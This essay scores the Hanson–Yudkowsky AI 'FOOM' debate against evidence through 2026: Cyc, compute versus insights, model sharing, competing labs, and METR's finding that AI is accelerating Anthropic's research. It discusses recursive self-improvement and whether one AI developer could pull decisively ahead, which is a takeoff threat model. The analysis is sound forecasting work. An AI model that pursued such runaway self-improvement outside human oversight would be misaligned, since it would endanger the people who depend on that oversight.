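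Hanson had answered a similar claim on Overcoming Bias after an earlier success in Go. A reader brought up Arimaa, another board game, in which a program had recently beaten the human champion. The program had gained about 400 rating points in a year, from a couple of changes worth about 80 points each, a few worth 25 to 35, and many small ones. He expected most innovation to look like this.

In the 2017 discussion, a reader proposed testing whether AI systems keep gaining abilities over many years without becoming more complicated. Hanson agreed that this was the most relevant kind of evidence. By that test, Yudkowsky's case has become stronger. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, writes that AI developers use many methods, but mostly to harness the intelligence that comes from one much simpler process, training a program to predict a very large body of data. The same basic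 design can now write code, translate and prove theorems. But much of the training data is human writing, so these systems depend heavily on the kind of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without.

### The 2023 scorecard

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a LessWrong post from 2023, is a much more detailed attempt to score the debate. Its writer used only the book of the debate, to avoid picking out either man's best or worst remarks. The writer looked for predictions on which there was already strong evidence, and asked of each whether events would have surprised someone who believed Hanson more than someone who believed Yudkowsky, or the reverse.

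| Yudkowsky's side of the question | Verdict in 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| Cyc will not work | Yudkowsky was right |
| AI will come before brain emulation | Yudkowsky was right |
| AIs will find it hard to trade what they have learned | Hanson was right |
| Improvements to one AI will be hard to transfer to others | Hanson was right |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson was right |
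| A good design can do without most human knowledge | Unclear |
| A few insights will be enough | Unclear |

The writer concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, but that anything from a draw to a clear win for him was defensible. The result is closer than three to two because the two predictions about sharing are nearly the same.

The writer also found it painful to search 700 pages for clear predictions. Yudkowsky had since recalled telling Hanson that people can design cars without a "Car Design Cortex", a hint that intelligence is general, but the writer could not find the remark in the book. Several readers disputed the verdicts. One suggested that a prediction "might have been astrology the whole time" if people still argue about it after its time has passed.

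### Copied brains or designed AI

Hanson thought emulations were slightly more likely than hand-written AI to come first, and Yudkowsky thought the opposite. Yudkowsky was right. Nobody has run a human mind as software, while GPT-6, as Patel notes, can solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the hardest in mathematics. This counts only slightly in his favour, because both men were very unsure about dates. Hanson's estimate of two to six decades for emulation extends to 2068.

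Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson foresaw what kind of AI would come first. Yudkowsky expected it to come from people who understood intelligence well enough to design it. Even a reader who thought Yudkowsky had won the debate said he had been too dismissive of large, simple neural networks. Hanson wrote that programs able to use Cyc should be feasible "well before" programs able to use ordinary human writing, but the opposite happened. Language models learn a lot of human knowledge from text, without anyone scanning a brain.

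This also matters for Hanson's view of safety. Emulations would start out with human loyalties, but it is much less clear how far a program that learned from people's writing shares their loyalties.

### Knowledge or design

In 2008 Hanson defended Cyc, a hand-built store of common-sense knowledge, arguing that "architecture is overrated", while Yudkowsky called nearly all of it "bogus". The evidence clearly favours Yudkowsky, since today's leading systems do not need Cyc. By 2011 Hanson had accepted that Cyc's creator, Douglas Lenat, might have "sought the wrong content or format".

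But Cyc could fail even if knowledge matters as much as Hanson thought. At the Jane Street debate, he imagined isolating a group of people with better-designed brains in a forest. He thought the rest of us would still outcompete them because we have so much more accumulated knowledge. Yudkowsky had already argued that the design of their brains let humans outcompete animals that had a head start of millions of years.

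The 2023 scorer thought language models were some evidence for Hanson. Developers train them on a large part of everything people have written, and argue about how much of it should be computer code or scientific papers. In Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model, 18 authors worked on the data, more than worked on the architecture. DeepMind's program for *StarCraft II*, a war game much messier than Go, also had to start from human games. Patel later compared data and model designs and found that better data explained more of the progress, which also fits Hanson's view.

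One reader of the scorecard added that AI systems mostly imitated human experts and made little new knowledge themselves. That was reasonable in 2023, but it is out of date now that AI has solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. The model tries many answers and learns from the ones that score well, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from its own games. So AI companies start with human knowledge, as Hanson expected, and then use practice to go beyond it, which fits Yudkowsky's view better. However, nobody has shown that an AI could become as broadly capable without learning from human writing.

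### Cheap insights or expensive computers

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that a mind about as clever as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer of the time, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996". In a debate at Jane Street, he guessed that "about ten" insights separated existing AI from something superhuman, and said that one or two might be the important ones. Hanson wrote afterwards that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously".

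For the next decade Hanson's description was much the better one. The 2023 scorer dates the change to AlexNet, a 2012 program for recognising images, which mattered mainly because its makers ran an old kind of neural network on graphics chips and could therefore make it far bigger. From 2012 to 2020 the computing power that went into machine-learning projects doubled about every six months. Over eight years that is

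2^16 ≈ 65,000

times as much. Someone who had believed Yudkowsky would have been very surprised.

More recent evidence is better for Yudkowsky. Kaplan, the chief science officer of Claude's developer, Anthropic, writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. He also writes that training most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had usually estimated.

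Even so, that limit is a long way from a desktop computer. If a good one in 2008 could do 100 billion operations a second, 10^26 operations would take it

10^26 / 10^11 = 10^15 seconds,

or about 32 million years. Yudkowsky could fairly say that he meant *running* a mind, which takes far less computing than training one. A reader of the scorecard made this point in 2023, when people were already running language models on laptops. Another replied that those models were much worse than the largest ones, and that a mind which can't keep learning lacks a large part of intelligence.

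Readers also disagreed about whether researchers had been short of computers or of ideas. One argued that people in 2008 would have made quick progress with the hardware they had if they had been given today's research papers. This can't be tested, and computing power and ideas are hard to separate because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

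Hanson was right that powerful AI would need a lot of hardware, and Yudkowsky was right that ideas would matter a great deal once people had that hardware. Yudkowsky's expectation that a small group might build it cheaply looks wrong so far. In 2006 the Singularity Institute was asking for money to build a self-improving AI itself, but today's leading systems come from some of the richest companies in the world. Who was right about the number of insights is less clear. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, credited GPT-4's gains over GPT-3 to a hundred little things, as Hanson would expect, but the transformer was one simple idea that helped almost everywhere.

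### Shared designs and private results

In 2008 Yudkowsky found it "very hard to imagine directly trading cognitive content" between AIs of different designs, while Hanson expected the designs to converge. The designs did converge. Nearly all the leading systems are neural networks, most of them transformers, and an improvement to the transformer can help with speech, images and text.

Whether AIs can trade what they have *learned* is less clear. The scorer sided with Hanson here too, because engineers routinely reuse parts of one network in another and can merge two networks by averaging their internal numbers. Several readers objected that averaging usually works only if the two networks began as copies of the same one, and that companies mostly train each new model from scratch, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Others pointed out that hobbyists improve small models by training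 them on the answers of large ones. The small model learns from examples instead of receiving a direct copy of what the large one learned, but this still spreads abilities from one project to another.

Since 2023 the companies have become more secretive. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

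Hanson was right that a discovery at one company would be useful to others. Otherwise, Anthropic would have had little reason to hide its discovery. But Yudkowsky's scenario also requires the leader to keep its discoveries to itself, and the leading companies are trying to do that. They also use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so outsiders can't easily tell how far ahead anyone is.

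An exception came in November 2026, when Pachocki published OpenAI's figures for how well its models predict text, although this showed competitors where the company stood. He thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it, and Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in reply. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky had suggested that competitors would share more if they had the same values and cared less about being the first to "reach the Holy Grail". The exchange is a small example of that, though the figures measure progress without revealing the methods behind it.

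### One leader or many

No AI project has outrun the rest of the world, so Hanson's view fits the record better so far. The lead has also changed hands. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of notes begun in 2024, the blogger writes in a comment on METR's report that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, which put it in first place. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, according to the comment, which let it catch up.

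Hanson expected a similarly close race to build emulations. But he described an industry in which thousands of firms would supply specialised parts, whereas today a handful of companies each build one general system and use it for almost everything, which is nearer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. These companies' revenues are also growing at very different rates. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at about tenfold. If that continued, one company would soon be much larger than the other, though revenue is only a rough guide to the quality of a company's research.

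Yudkowsky's more important claim, that the leader would pull away once its AI could do the outsiders' work itself, is untested because no AI can do that yet. The close race in 2026 doesn't count against this claim, since he didn't say when it would happen.

### How fast is AI improving?

METR's review is the best public evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and they were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. They tentatively estimated that help from AI now accounts for about 80 per cent of it.

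Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and only 1.4 times if models from other companies are included. Most of the tasks had clear answers, so the result may not apply to work without them. Still, it surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

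If AI help really did double the pace, it must have helped the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Capability depends on both better algorithms and more computing power in training, so

growth in capability = growth from algorithms + growth from computing.

Suppose the total doubles while computing grows at its old rate. If computing had been contributing half as much as algorithms, the total would rise from 1.5 (1 + 0.5) to 3, so algorithms would have to contribute 2.5 instead of 1. If the two had been contributing equally, algorithms would have to contribute three times as much as before.

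Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, progress on algorithms is proportional to

√(labour × computing for experiments).

Making that progress two to three times as fast with the same computers takes four to nine times as much labour (2² to 3²). Cotra raises this to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12. These numbers are very uncertain, but they illustrate a point Yudkowsky made against Engelbart, that a large gain in one part of the work gives a much smaller gain overall. The same limit applies to Yudkowsky's own scenario until AI can get around the shortage of computers.

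nostalgebraist doubts that AI's help is the main cause. On this account, OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by about the same amount, when they began large-scale training of models that reason through a problem before answering. AI agents were still too weak in 2024 to explain the first speed-up, so there may be no need to use them to explain the second. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* supports part of this, finding strong signs of acceleration on three of four measures and linking them to reasoning models.

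METR's conclusion partly fits this explanation, because its team thought causes other than AI help had probably mattered more in late 2025 than they do now. But outsiders can't check how much more, because Anthropic removed METR's reasons from the public version.

AI companies' revenue has also grown faster each year. The combined revenue of the leading companies Todd tracks, which don't include Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. At the 2026 rate, revenue doubles every four months, not much slower than the 13 weeks at the slow end of the range that Hanson's growth modes imply for the whole economy. But these companies are still a small part of the economy, and their combined growth can speed up even if no single company's growth does. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 9 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another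 starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected AI to help improve AI, and METR's evidence supports them against people who doubted that it would, but it does not favour either man over the other. The world economy is nowhere near doubling in weeks, as Hanson forecast, and Anthropic's progress has sped up over months, without the jump in "weeks or hours" that Yudkowsky described. Both forecasts were about what happens after machines can replace human researchers, so both remain untested. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

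### Why both sides can claim the same facts

Reasoning models offer some support for both Yudkowsky and Hanson. If nostalgebraist is right, a single idea doubled the pace of progress at each company that adopted it, which sounds like Yudkowsky's account of insight. But the idea reached a second company about a year later, and that company then caught up, which sounds like Hanson's account of sharing.

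Yudkowsky and Hanson also compare different things. In discussing AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky compares a program with what it could do two years earlier, or with centuries of human players. Hanson compares it with everything the world economy does, and by that standard almost any single program looks small. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but he describes today's AI as worse than people at almost everything, because a program that can solve a famous mathematical problem can't yet do his video editor's job.

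Yudkowsky's theory is also harder to test, because it predicts a break at a level of ability that no AI has reached. He can treat slow or widely shared progress before then as irrelevant. But in 2017 he argued that people can learn about the speed of progress without waiting for self-improvement. If AlphaGo Zero counts in his favour for that reason, the years in which AI depended on ever larger computers should count against him. Hanson has a similar problem. He gave AlphaGo Zero little weight because it did only one thing, so he should give more weight to language models, which do many things with one fairly simple design.

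In his interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said he could change his mind if he saw large single innovations that greatly improve a system, or evidence of important design differences between human brains and those of other primates. He also suggested tracking how many American jobs machines take over. None of these would directly settle who gains from a takeoff. A more direct test is whether a company's lead grows or shrinks once its AI does most of the research. The public version of METR's report shows Anthropic speeding up, but AI companies have the most reason to keep secret the kind of evidence that might show whether it is pulling away from its rivals.
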